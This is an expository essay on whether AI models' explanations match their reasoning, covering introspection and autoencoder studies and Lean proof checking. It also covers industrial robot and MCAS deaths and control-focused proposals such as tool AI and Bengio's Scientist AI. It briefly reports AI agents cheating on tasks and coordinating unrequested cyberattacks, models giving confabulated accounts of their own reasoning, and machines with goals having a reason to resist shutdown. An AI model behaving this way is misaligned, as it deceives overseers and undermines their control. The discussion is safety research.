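All eight models whose reasoning could be scored defended the argument they had written before the verdict better than the one they gave afterwards, but the difference was very small. The average advantage was between 0.002 and 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. The smallest difference, for the relevance of individual answers, could be due to chance. The others probably aren't, because the study had more than 3,000 pairs of scores, but a reader would hardly notice them.

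The comparison may also have favoured the earlier reasoning. Models normally can't see their chain of thought once they have answered, so the researchers pasted it back in before questioning them. A model therefore had both texts in front of it when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending that. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out this explanation. They have a better answer to the objection that the reasoning was longer, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its reasoning better than its justification even though the version of the reasoning they scored was a shorter summary.

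Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the models' reasoning but 16 per cent of their justifications, while arguments that weighed an action against values were less common in the justifications. Someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the models' reasoning relied on consequences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for defences of its verdicts, and only 1 per cent of them failed on at least one criterion. But it was also the model with encrypted reasoning, so the researchers could not tell whether it had argued the same way before reaching those verdicts.

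In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) doubts that a chain of thought is reasoning. He describes a language model as a fixed rule that turns the preceding text into probabilities for the next word. Training makes these probabilities match the patterns in a body of text, and nothing in the process forces the model to be logical. He also cites a study in which nonsensical chains of thought improved performance on some tasks, so written steps can evidently help a model without being its reasons.

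His description of the mechanism doesn't show that models can't reason, because it also fits systems that are perfectly logical. A program that adds numbers correctly and prints the digits one by one is also a fixed rule from preceding text to the next symbol. But Højer also proposes a test, which is more useful. If x′ is a version of question x with the same logic, such as the same sum about a different child, the model's probabilities for each answer y should hardly change:

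½ × Σ |P(y | x) − P(y | x′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 12, a probability of 0.95 when the sum is about Tom and 0.80 when it is about Aisha, and gives the rest to 7. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 0.15. Aisha's name affected the answer, so an explanation that mentioned only the arithmetic would be incomplete. The studies Højer cites found that models often failed such tests, but those models were weaker than the ones available in October 2026.

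### What models can detect in themselves

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models know anything about their own workings or, as the addition example might suggest, only repeat what people say about theirs. He recorded a model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters and again as it read the same text in ordinary letters. The difference between the two was a pattern associated with shouting. He then added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

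Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the injected pattern had made it write anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred it from its own text. It very rarely claimed to notice a thought when Lindsey hadn't injected one.

This is evidence of some access to an internal state, but the access was poor. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected idea only about 20 per cent of the time. It missed weak injections, and strong ones could make its output incoherent. Noticing an idea is also much easier than knowing its effect, so a model might correctly report a thought about shouting and still be wrong about whether that thought affected its answer.

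Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended a choice of face they hadn't made. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the idea of bread into its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The model seems to have checked the word against a record of its earlier state, a sensible method, but it reached the wrong conclusion because Lindsey had altered the record.

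In 2026 Anthropic introduced another method, the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't ask the model about itself in conversation. It uses two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in a few phrases of English. The other copy reads the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Researchers measure success as

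1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared error of always guessing the average state).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The Claude models tested scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then gives the state's purpose, which is to help the model break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words to rebuild the state. If so, researchers could delete the purpose, or replace it with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and get much the same score.

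They contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers thought that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. To test this, they replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the model would probably have answered something else.

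The objection is correct, and some of Anthropic's own results support it. When researchers removed claims about the input text from the descriptions, removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction most. But removing a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text than if it wasn't. The score therefore rewards descriptions for being related to the text as well as for being true, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training. The tests also covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model was doing.

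The descriptions can still be useful. In one case, a model ignored the result from a tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the autoencoder's description, the model was relying on a stored answer, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this. Anthropic recommends treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are hardest to find in the cases that matter most, such as a belief the model never states. This is a serious limitation, but a method that is often right where researchers can check it deserves some trust where they can't.

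A full self-report would have to cover a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, as well as its active concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that knowing which ideas are active in a system isn't enough. A system that represents the claim that a certain group is often refused loans might believe the claim, or it might have refusing them loans as a goal, and the difference would matter to an applicant from that group. Lindsey's experiment tested whether a model could name an active idea, which is only the beginning of such a report.

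### Proofs that need no self-report

Some reasons can be checked without knowing anything about how a machine found them. The clearest examples are mathematical proofs. If a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then

a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n),

so the sum of two even numbers is even. This argument is just as good if whoever wrote it copied it from a book, found it in a dream or wanted to deceive the reader.

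Lean is a computer program that checks proofs. A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from accepted rules and earlier results. If the proof passes, a mathematician can accept it even if whoever produced it is usually wrong, whereas the only reason to trust a chicken sexer's judgement is his record.

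Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems in ordinary English, so human graders had to read its arguments. The English proofs may be just as good, but accepting them means trusting the graders. When a model's manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a reader first needs to find out whether Lean has checked the main theorem or only some of the steps leading to it, because a person still has to read anything Lean hasn't checked.

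Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the manuscript's title. Someone might leave out a condition or define a term in an unusual way and so prove something much easier. Checking for this requires reading the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. Lean also lets a writer skip a step by typing "sorry". It gives a warning, and anyone relying on the proof should make sure there are no such gaps.

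A checked proof also may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true, because it can run to thousands of lines in which no single idea stands out. Similarly, a chess program can prove that a move forces checkmate without teaching the player anything she can use in another game. Mathematicians therefore still value proofs they can follow, and a model that can produce only unreadable proofs has justified its results without explaining them well.

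Producing correct proofs isn't sufficient for intelligence either, at least in principle. A simple program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and have Lean check each one, and it would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 characters, too many for any computer to check. Like Block's table of conversations, this unintelligent method is conceivable but impossible in practice. A long proof of a new theorem is therefore strong evidence that the machine did something cleverer than trying every string.

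On the justification reading, a machine could satisfy the reason-giving criterion in mathematics better than most people do, even if everything it said about its own thinking was false. Proof checking works much less well outside mathematics, because Lean could verify that a diagnosis follows from certain medical assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the patient has a fever.

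### Explaining as one more kind of performance

Choi fits explanations into a theory of intelligence by treating explaining as a skill, like translating or multiplying. His reason is that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces another output using the same mechanism, with the original answer now part of its input. A system has the skill if a mechanism of fixed size can keep giving correct and genuinely different justifications as the range of questions grows. A system that defended every answer with "experts agree" would fail because its outputs would be nearly all the same.

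In the addition example, the proposal sensibly implies that Claude knows how to justify sums even though it adds in another way, because it can describe the school method for any two numbers. Similarly, a mathematics teacher who uses a shortcut in her head can still explain addition by teaching her class to carry.

But a pupil might ask the teacher how she herself got the answer so quickly, and if she described carrying, she would be wrong. Justifying a sum is a different skill from reporting how one did it, and Claude was good at justifying but bad at reporting. People can often report correctly at a level of description between brain cells and textbook arguments. The teacher can say that she rounded 59 up to 60 and took 1 away without knowing anything about neurons. Anthropic's researchers described the two paths at this same level, so Choi is too quick to play down the skill of reporting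 on the grounds that people don't report their neural activity either.

Choi wants explanations to be correct, but his formula for intelligence density counts independent outputs whether they are right or wrong. He accepts this, and says that a system that generalises widely but gives wrong outputs is badly calibrated, not unintelligent. By the formula alone, a model that invented a new false reason for each answer would score as highly as one whose reasons were true. Measuring skill at explaining therefore requires a separate test of correctness. Lean provides one for proofs, and the clue experiments provide a partial one for reports of causes. For moral dilemmas, the only test is the judgement of other people or other models.

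It would also help to ask models to justify answers they hadn't given. If a model defends "nitrogen" as convincingly as "carbon dioxide", its justifications are weak evidence of which answer is right, though it may be good at arguing, which takes some intelligence. A model can't justify a false statement in Lean, because no valid proof of one exists unless the rules are inconsistent.

A weakness of the proposal is that it treats explaining and answering as separate skills, whereas in people they often help each other. The doctor who knew why tetracycline is bad for children could tell when to prescribe it anyway. Writing out a chain of thought often improves a model's answers too. But when Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them in 2023, the effect varied greatly from task to task, so the explanation was part of the method for some tasks but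 had little effect on the answer for others.

Arithmetic offers a simple way to test whether the ability to explain a method is connected to the ability to apply it. In base 8, people carry when a column reaches 8 instead of 10. To add 36 and 57, they add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one 8 and 5 left over, so they write 5 and carry 1, and the full answer is 115. Someone who understands why carrying works can adapt it to the new base. A model that relied on memorised sums would write 3 as the last digit, because 6 + 7 ends in 3 in ordinary arithmetic, even if it could recite the school method perfectly.

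## Industrial robots and machines limited to programmed movement

Unlike a language model, which can discuss almost anything but can't lift a box, most factory robots weld, paint and carry things but don't draw conclusions or talk. Car makers have used these robots since 1961, so they are a good test of the claim that machines are safe when people confine them to programmed movement.

### A robot that repeats its steps

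*OUTPUT*, a paper on choreography and industrial robots, says that two inventors devised the Unimate in 1959. The Unimate is often considered the first industrial robot arm, and its first successful job was at a General Motors die-casting plant, where machines shape parts from molten metal.

A typical robot arm has six joints, each with its own motor. A programmer moves the arm to one position after another with a handheld controller, which stores the angle of every joint. A program for unloading a casting machine might have eight steps: wait for the signal that the mould is open, reach in, close the gripper, pull back, swing round to the conveyor, open the gripper, swing back, and signal the casting machine to start again. The controller calculates the angles between the stored positions, so the arm follows almost exactly the same path every time.

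Nothing in this program refers to people. If a worker's hand is where the part should be, the gripper closes on the hand.

### Two deaths

On 25 January 1979, a robot that fetched parts from storage shelves killed Robert Williams, 25, at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. According to Schneier on Security's *On Robots Killing People*, workers had decided the robot was going too slowly, and Williams climbed into a storage rack to help. The one-ton machine hit him in the head. Layne (2023) reports in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

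His family sued the manufacturer, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says that the jury deliberated for two and a half hours and ordered the company to pay $10 million.

Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki factory in Japan in 1981, and there are two very different accounts of how. The Schneier essay repeats one by Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote a book on robots and criminal law. Hallevy says the robot treated Urada as a threat and worked out that the best way to remove him was to push him into the next machine. If that were true, Urada's death would be an early example of a machine reaching a dangerous conclusion by deduction.

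A reader's comment below the essay quotes a newspaper report with a more ordinary explanation. Factory officials said that unhooking the wire fence around the robot would have cut off its power, but that Urada had apparently jumped over the fence. He switched the robot to manual control, then accidentally brushed against the on-switch, and its claw pushed him against another machine. The officials had a motive to blame Urada, but their account is much more likely than Hallevy's because it requires the robot only to move, whereas his requires a factory robot of 1981 to recognise threats and compare ways of removing them.

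### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a national census of fatal injuries at work for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". He then read the descriptions and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017 that involved a robot. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile robots. According to the descriptions, in 32 cases the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

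At least 24 people died during maintenance. Layne found details of the work in 17 of these cases. Twelve of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Earlier investigations by his institute and its state partners describe similar deaths. One worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

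In each case, the machine made a movement it was supposed to make while a person was in the way, so better programming of the movement would not have helped much. Most of the 41 deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, but most robots in those years were traditional, so this doesn't show that other kinds are safer.

The total is uncertain. Layne thinks his search probably missed some deaths, because it could find only those whose descriptions contained one of his search terms. An earlier count by the same institute was higher, at 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and a broader one will give a higher count.

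Even 61 deaths in 24 years is a small number for a country the size of the United States. Layne's count stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. The risk from each robot has therefore probably fallen, though a proper comparison would need the number of robots in American factories and the hours people spent near them.

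Injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

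### A program that crashed two aircraft

Far more people died because of MCAS, an automatic control on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing added this software because the aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

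On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after another false reading, killing 157 people.

MCAS fits the definition of programmed movement because people had fixed its response to the sensor in advance. It had no goal of its own and made no plans. It did what its program required, and the fault lay in a rule that relied on one sensor and in Boeing's failure to tell pilots about the system in their manual.

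Boeing's revised MCAS software compares the two angle sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The comparison is a small piece of reasoning, since two very different readings of the same angle can't both be right. Adding this deduction made MCAS safer, but the crashes don't show that it needed to be intelligent, because people could write the missing check in advance.

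### Fences, force and stopping distance

A fence protects people from a robot that can't detect them. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a gate in the fence must have an interlock. This device stops the dangerous parts when someone opens the gate and prevents them from starting until the gate is closed. If a person could reach the robot's arm before it stops, the gate must stay locked until the danger has passed. Every machine must also have an emergency stop, unless the stop wouldn't reduce the risk or the machine is portable and held or guided by hand. Under the regulation, these stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

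Maintenance is harder because someone has to go inside the fence. The regulation requires manufacturers to design machines that people can service at a standstill, and to fit switches that cut all power and can be locked in the off position. Layne also recommends servicing machines with the power locked off. A worker who locks the switch and keeps the key can clear a jam without depending on the program or on colleagues who may not know she is there. When a machine has to move with its guard open, for example so that a technician can find a fault, its dangerous functions may run only while the technician holds a control.

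Some newer robots work beside people without a fence, so engineers limit the force of a collision. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes the German Aerospace Center's tests of a lightweight robot arm holding sharp tools, including a screwdriver and a knife. The researchers tested it on lamb tissue and artificial skin and, in some controlled experiments, on a human arm. Without collision detection, even this lightweight robot could push a tool deep into soft tissue.

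Engineers can also make a robot stop before it touches anyone. A scanner measures how far away the nearest person is, and the robot brakes if she comes too close. The minimum distance depends on how far the person and the robot can both move before the robot is still:

distance = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d.

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and d is how far it travels while stopping. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards her at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. She covers 1.6 × 0.4, or 0.64 metres, in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it begins to brake and 0.15 metres afterwards:

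0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres.

Engineers then add allowances for errors in the scanner's measurements and for a hand that reaches past the point where the scanner detects it.

If the robot moved at 2.0 metres per second with the same brakes, it would need 0.6 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop, and the required distance would rise to 1.92 metres. The calculation assumes that people walk. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.45 metres even with the slower robot.

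The formula does not depend on how the robot's path was chosen. An arm that repeats eight stored steps and an arm run by a neural network need the same 0.89 metres if they have the same maximum speed and brakes. This is true only if the speed limit and the brakes work independently of the network, because otherwise a mistake by the network could disable them.

The Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act beyond a "defined task and movement space", though people don't have to fix their movements in advance. The regulation also forbids any change to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. When a safety component itself uses this kind of machine learning, an outside body must assess it, according to the European Parliament. Limiting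 the space a machine can move in is less restrictive than programming its movements, and it directly addresses the cause of most of the deaths Layne counted, a moving machine in the same place as a person.

### Where programming ends

Programmed movement includes fixed responses to sensors, like those of MCAS, as well as fixed sequences. A robot that carries boxes might stop when someone breaks a beam of light, or take boxes over 10 kilograms to a different shelf.

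People write all of these rules but can't always foresee how the rules will work together. A machine with 20 yes-or-no sensors can face 2^20 combinations of readings, or more than a million. Its engineers may have fixed a response to every combination without having thought about most of them.

A warehouse robot may go further and plan, using a map to search for a route to its destination. On a grid with ten junctions along each side, there are 48,620 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, and blocked aisles can force the robot to take a longer one. People wrote the search program but did not choose the route. If the robot goes round by the loading bay because its map shows two blocked aisles, it has deduced its route from facts, as MYCIN deduced a diagnosis. Programmed movement therefore ends roughly where this kind of planning begins.

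With learned control, people don't write the rules either. Engineers train a neural network, using examples or rewards for successful attempts, to turn camera images into motor commands. Like the X-ray program, such a network may perform no deduction in the narrow sense, so a ban on deduction could forbid the route planner but allow a robot whose movements nobody had programmed. Someone who wants predictable machines needs the limit on movement as well as the ban on deduction, or a much broader definition of deduction.

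### What the AI Act counts as inference

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, so it has to draw a line of this kind. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The eight-step casting robot is clearly outside the definition, and MCAS presumably is too.

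The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain in more detail which systems count as AI. They treat machine learning as inference, and one of their examples of an AI system is a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by trial and error. They also include systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. That description fits MYCIN, even though people wrote all its rules.

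The European Commission's guidelines exclude what they call classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by rules people have given it. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, worked in roughly this way, so it might not count as an AI system, while MYCIN, a 1970s program that asked doctors about Gram stains, would. The Commission says that heuristic programs may lack the adaptability of systems that learn from experience, but MYCIN didn't learn from experience either.

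The warehouse robot's route planner could arguably be classified either way. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as inference, but route searches often use a classical heuristic, such as trying the junctions nearest to the destination first.

The Act's line also differs from the limit on movement because the guidelines say that inferring how to generate outputs refers to the building of a system. If engineers let a program learn the fastest way to unload the casting machine and then froze the result, the arm would repeat one path. It would probably count as an AI system because of how it was built, although its movement would be as fixed as the Unimate's. The Machinery Regulation raises a similar question. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* says that a model whose parameters no longer change may still count as "self-evolving"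 if its training enabled it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek is a certification company, so this is only its reading of the law.

These oddities matter less for the Act than they would for a ban on every machine that "infers". The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act, so misclassifying a system often has no consequence. In July 2026, the European Union also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery out of the Act. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. A ban would be much more severe, and it would treat MYCIN as more dangerous than MCAS.

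### What fixed movement achieves and gives up

Fixed movement makes a machine much easier to test. Engineers can run the whole sequence, measure the space the arm passes through and put a fence around it. Unless something breaks, every cycle will be the same. A fixed route also keeps a robot from delivering a part along a pedestrian path because it is quickest, which a robot that plans its own route might do if nobody had marked the path as forbidden. These advantages explain why factories still use fixed sequences for jobs that never change.

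Machines that have to interpret their surroundings can fail in ways that machines following a fixed sequence can't. A car on a public road can't follow a fixed sequence, so it is exposed to these failures. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, official estimates implicate Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in more than 40 deaths since 2016. The essay also describes cars that misread road markings or swerved into trees. The death count alone doesn't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than a human driver, because that also depends on the distance driven and the number of crashes the system prevented.

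Fixed movement works only if everything is where the programmer expected it to be. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Rodney Brooks describes humanoid robots that perform on stage among props placed to the millimetre. When he appeared beside some of them, people warned him not to touch the props because moving one would make the robot fail, and the robot wouldn't detect that it had failed.

Brooks contrasts industrial robots with the robots that went into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the tsunami of March 2011. iRobot, a company he had co-founded, sent six machines about a week after the disaster. Four weighed 18 kilograms each and had a long arm. They opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of dials and pipes from places where a person could spend only a few minutes a year. Sometimes they worked in pairs, one relaying the other's radio signal. The two larger robots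 cleared debris and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner.

Nobody could have programmed a path through those buildings in advance, because nobody knew what was blocking the way. People steered the robots from a console and decided which piles of rubble to climb. But the robots could also build maps, plan paths and right themselves after a fall, and a robot that lost contact with its operators could go back the way it had come. A robot strictly limited to programmed movement could not have made that return journey, because no one had fixed the steps beforehand, and it might have been stuck in a corridor that the others needed.

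Brooks had an obvious interest in praising his own company's machines, but he also quotes Satoshi Tadokoro, who sent his own robots to the plant later that year. Tadokoro thought that shutting down the reactors would have taken considerably longer without iRobot's machines. The case is stronger evidence against the claim that robots can only follow fixed sequences than against the milder claim that a person must steer them, because human operators made most of the important decisions.

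Companies now want robots to deal with unfamiliar situations without an operator. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models into its humanoid robot, Atlas. These models turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Hyundai, which owns most of Boston Dynamics, plans to start using Atlas in a car factory in 2028, at first to sort parts into the order workers need them. An arm with a fixed program could do this if every part always arrived in the same position. A learned model could cope with a part that was upside down or in the wrong box, although the announcement does not show how often it would succeed.

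Nobody can list all the movements such a robot might make, so its safety has to come from limits on its speed, force and working area. It is also harder to stop than an arm bolted to the floor. If an emergency stop cuts its power, a two-legged robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect, so engineers have to allow for its height as well as its stopping distance.

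## Proposals for machines that reason but do not act

Most serious proposals for restricting advanced AI would produce a machine that draws conclusions but leaves it to people to act on them, the opposite of a casting robot, which moves without drawing conclusions. Each of the four proposals described here removes something different from the machine, but they all keep deduction.

### Tools, services and three properties kept apart

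In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research group the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it does not try to achieve any goal in the world. It shows a route, which the driver can ignore.

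Karnofsky had also sketched a "tool AI" as a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and reports the best action. An agent could run the same program with the last line changed to carry out the action instead of reporting it. Tool AI therefore keeps prediction and planning and removes only the power to act without approval. This is meant to prevent a machine from carrying out a plan that its user would have rejected. The protection depends on how well the user can judge the plan, which may be well enough for a drive across town but not for a thousand-page plan to reorganise a hospital.

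Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of superintelligence as a collection of services rather than the single goal-pursuing mind that earlier writers had usually imagined. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, such as one that translates a manual by noon on one computer and then stops. Together, the services could do almost any intellectual work, including AI research. Drexler removes the open-ended goal because a system that pursues one indefinitely has a reason to gather power. He still allows for agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products" in a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*.

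Many readers pictured a separate system for each task, but one large language model now does thousands of jobs. The limits can still apply to each job. However, a company that tells a model every morning to make as much money as possible by evening has something close to an agent with an open-ended goal, even though each day's job is bounded.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre predicts that AI will displace people in the economy and eventually control civilisation if the present race continues. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to forbid machines that combine all three at a level above human ability. He would allow many other kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, which have autonomy and some intelligence but little generality, and research assistants that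 only answer questions, which have generality and intelligence but little autonomy.

Aguirre wrote that existing systems were already intelligent and general but had limited autonomy. They have since become more autonomous. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discussed recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on their tasks and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

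### How Scientist AI would make a prediction

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed the most detailed of the four proposals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of a machine only if it has intelligence, goals of its own, and "affordances", meaning actions through which it can change the world. The paper's design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the machine's actions to giving probabilities.

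Bengio and colleagues are concerned about the danger of a machine with goals that nobody meant to give it. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve much once someone switches it off. They think present training methods encourage unintended goals, because developers train models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the models for answers that people approve of.

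Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−length) × P(data | theory),

where the length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory that needs ten more bits than a rival therefore starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller, and has to predict the data 1,024 times better to catch up.

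Suppose a hospital asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. One theory, with a weight of 0.5, says that the body breaks the drug down harmlessly and puts the chance of damage at 0.01. Another, with a weight of 0.3, says that some patients break it down too slowly and puts the chance at 0.10. The last, with a weight of 0.2, says that the drug turns into a poison and puts the chance at 0.50. Scientist AI would multiply each chance by the theory's weight and add up the results:

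0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.135.

A program that used only the most likely theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. The average is 13.5 per cent, and about three quarters of it comes from the theory with the smallest weight. This is the main safety advantage of averaging, because a doctor should know about a serious danger even if it is probably not real.

New evidence changes the weights. Suppose a blood test comes back clear, a result with a probability of 0.9 under each of the first two theories but 0.2 if the drug turns into a poison. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability and rescaling gives new weights of about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, and the risk falls to about 0.07. The test was useful because the probability of a clear result depended on which theory was true. Bengio and colleagues want to choose scientific experiments on this basis. The machine would suggest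 the experiments most likely to distinguish between the competing theories, people would carry them out, and the results would go into the data.

In practice there are too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. The network can miss a theory entirely. If nobody had thought of the poison, the other two theories would have weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and the reported risk would be 0.044 instead of 0.135. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the machine all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. That would help with known dangers but not new ones.

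The design also separates what people say from what is true. If a company states on its website that its drug is safe, the machine records only that the company said so. The company may have said it because the drug is safe, or because it wants to sell the drug. A language model trained to continue text has no such separation built in, and may repeat the claim because it is common.

### Explanation as part of the design

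People can ask Scientist AI to justify its answer, and then to justify any part of that justification. Its theories consist of statements in ordinary or formal language, so its explanations are supposed to use the same kind of statements as its reasoning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and these estimates feed into the final answer. If an argument has three steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so an argument that sounds convincing at every step can still get a modest score.

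This would be an improvement on Claude's claim that it had carried the 1, since carrying played no part in finding the sum. But the explanations would be incomplete. The Predictor can also answer immediately, without the Explainer, and according to the 2025 paper, these quick answers will probably remain mostly uninterpretable, like a physicist's sense of how water will flow. Even when the machine uses written statements, a neural network still produces the probability of each one, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the network might contain knowledge that never appears in any statement.

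Scientist AI would come closer to meeting the reason-giving criterion than any opaque model, but Bengio and colleagues want explanations for safety. They don't claim that a machine that gives no explanations would be unintelligent.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have since promised it 300 million Canadian dollars.

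The main published result so far is the mathematical argument in the 2026 paper. It concerns a training rule that nothing may reward the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. Developers may train it to predict consequences, but they may not choose one version over another because its answers led to better consequences. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls such a system "disinterested" because it has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

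The argument considers all the Predictors that training could produce and groups them by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply a group's share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion were dangerous to begin with, and training could multiply that share by no more than a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

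These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and very few of the possible patterns of error do. They think C is small because training does not directly reward causing harm. The argument about R is more convincing for harm that requires a long secret plan than for harm that one bad answer could cause, and they limit their claim to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. The argument about C would fail if training rewarded some feature that happened to be common among dangerous Predictors.

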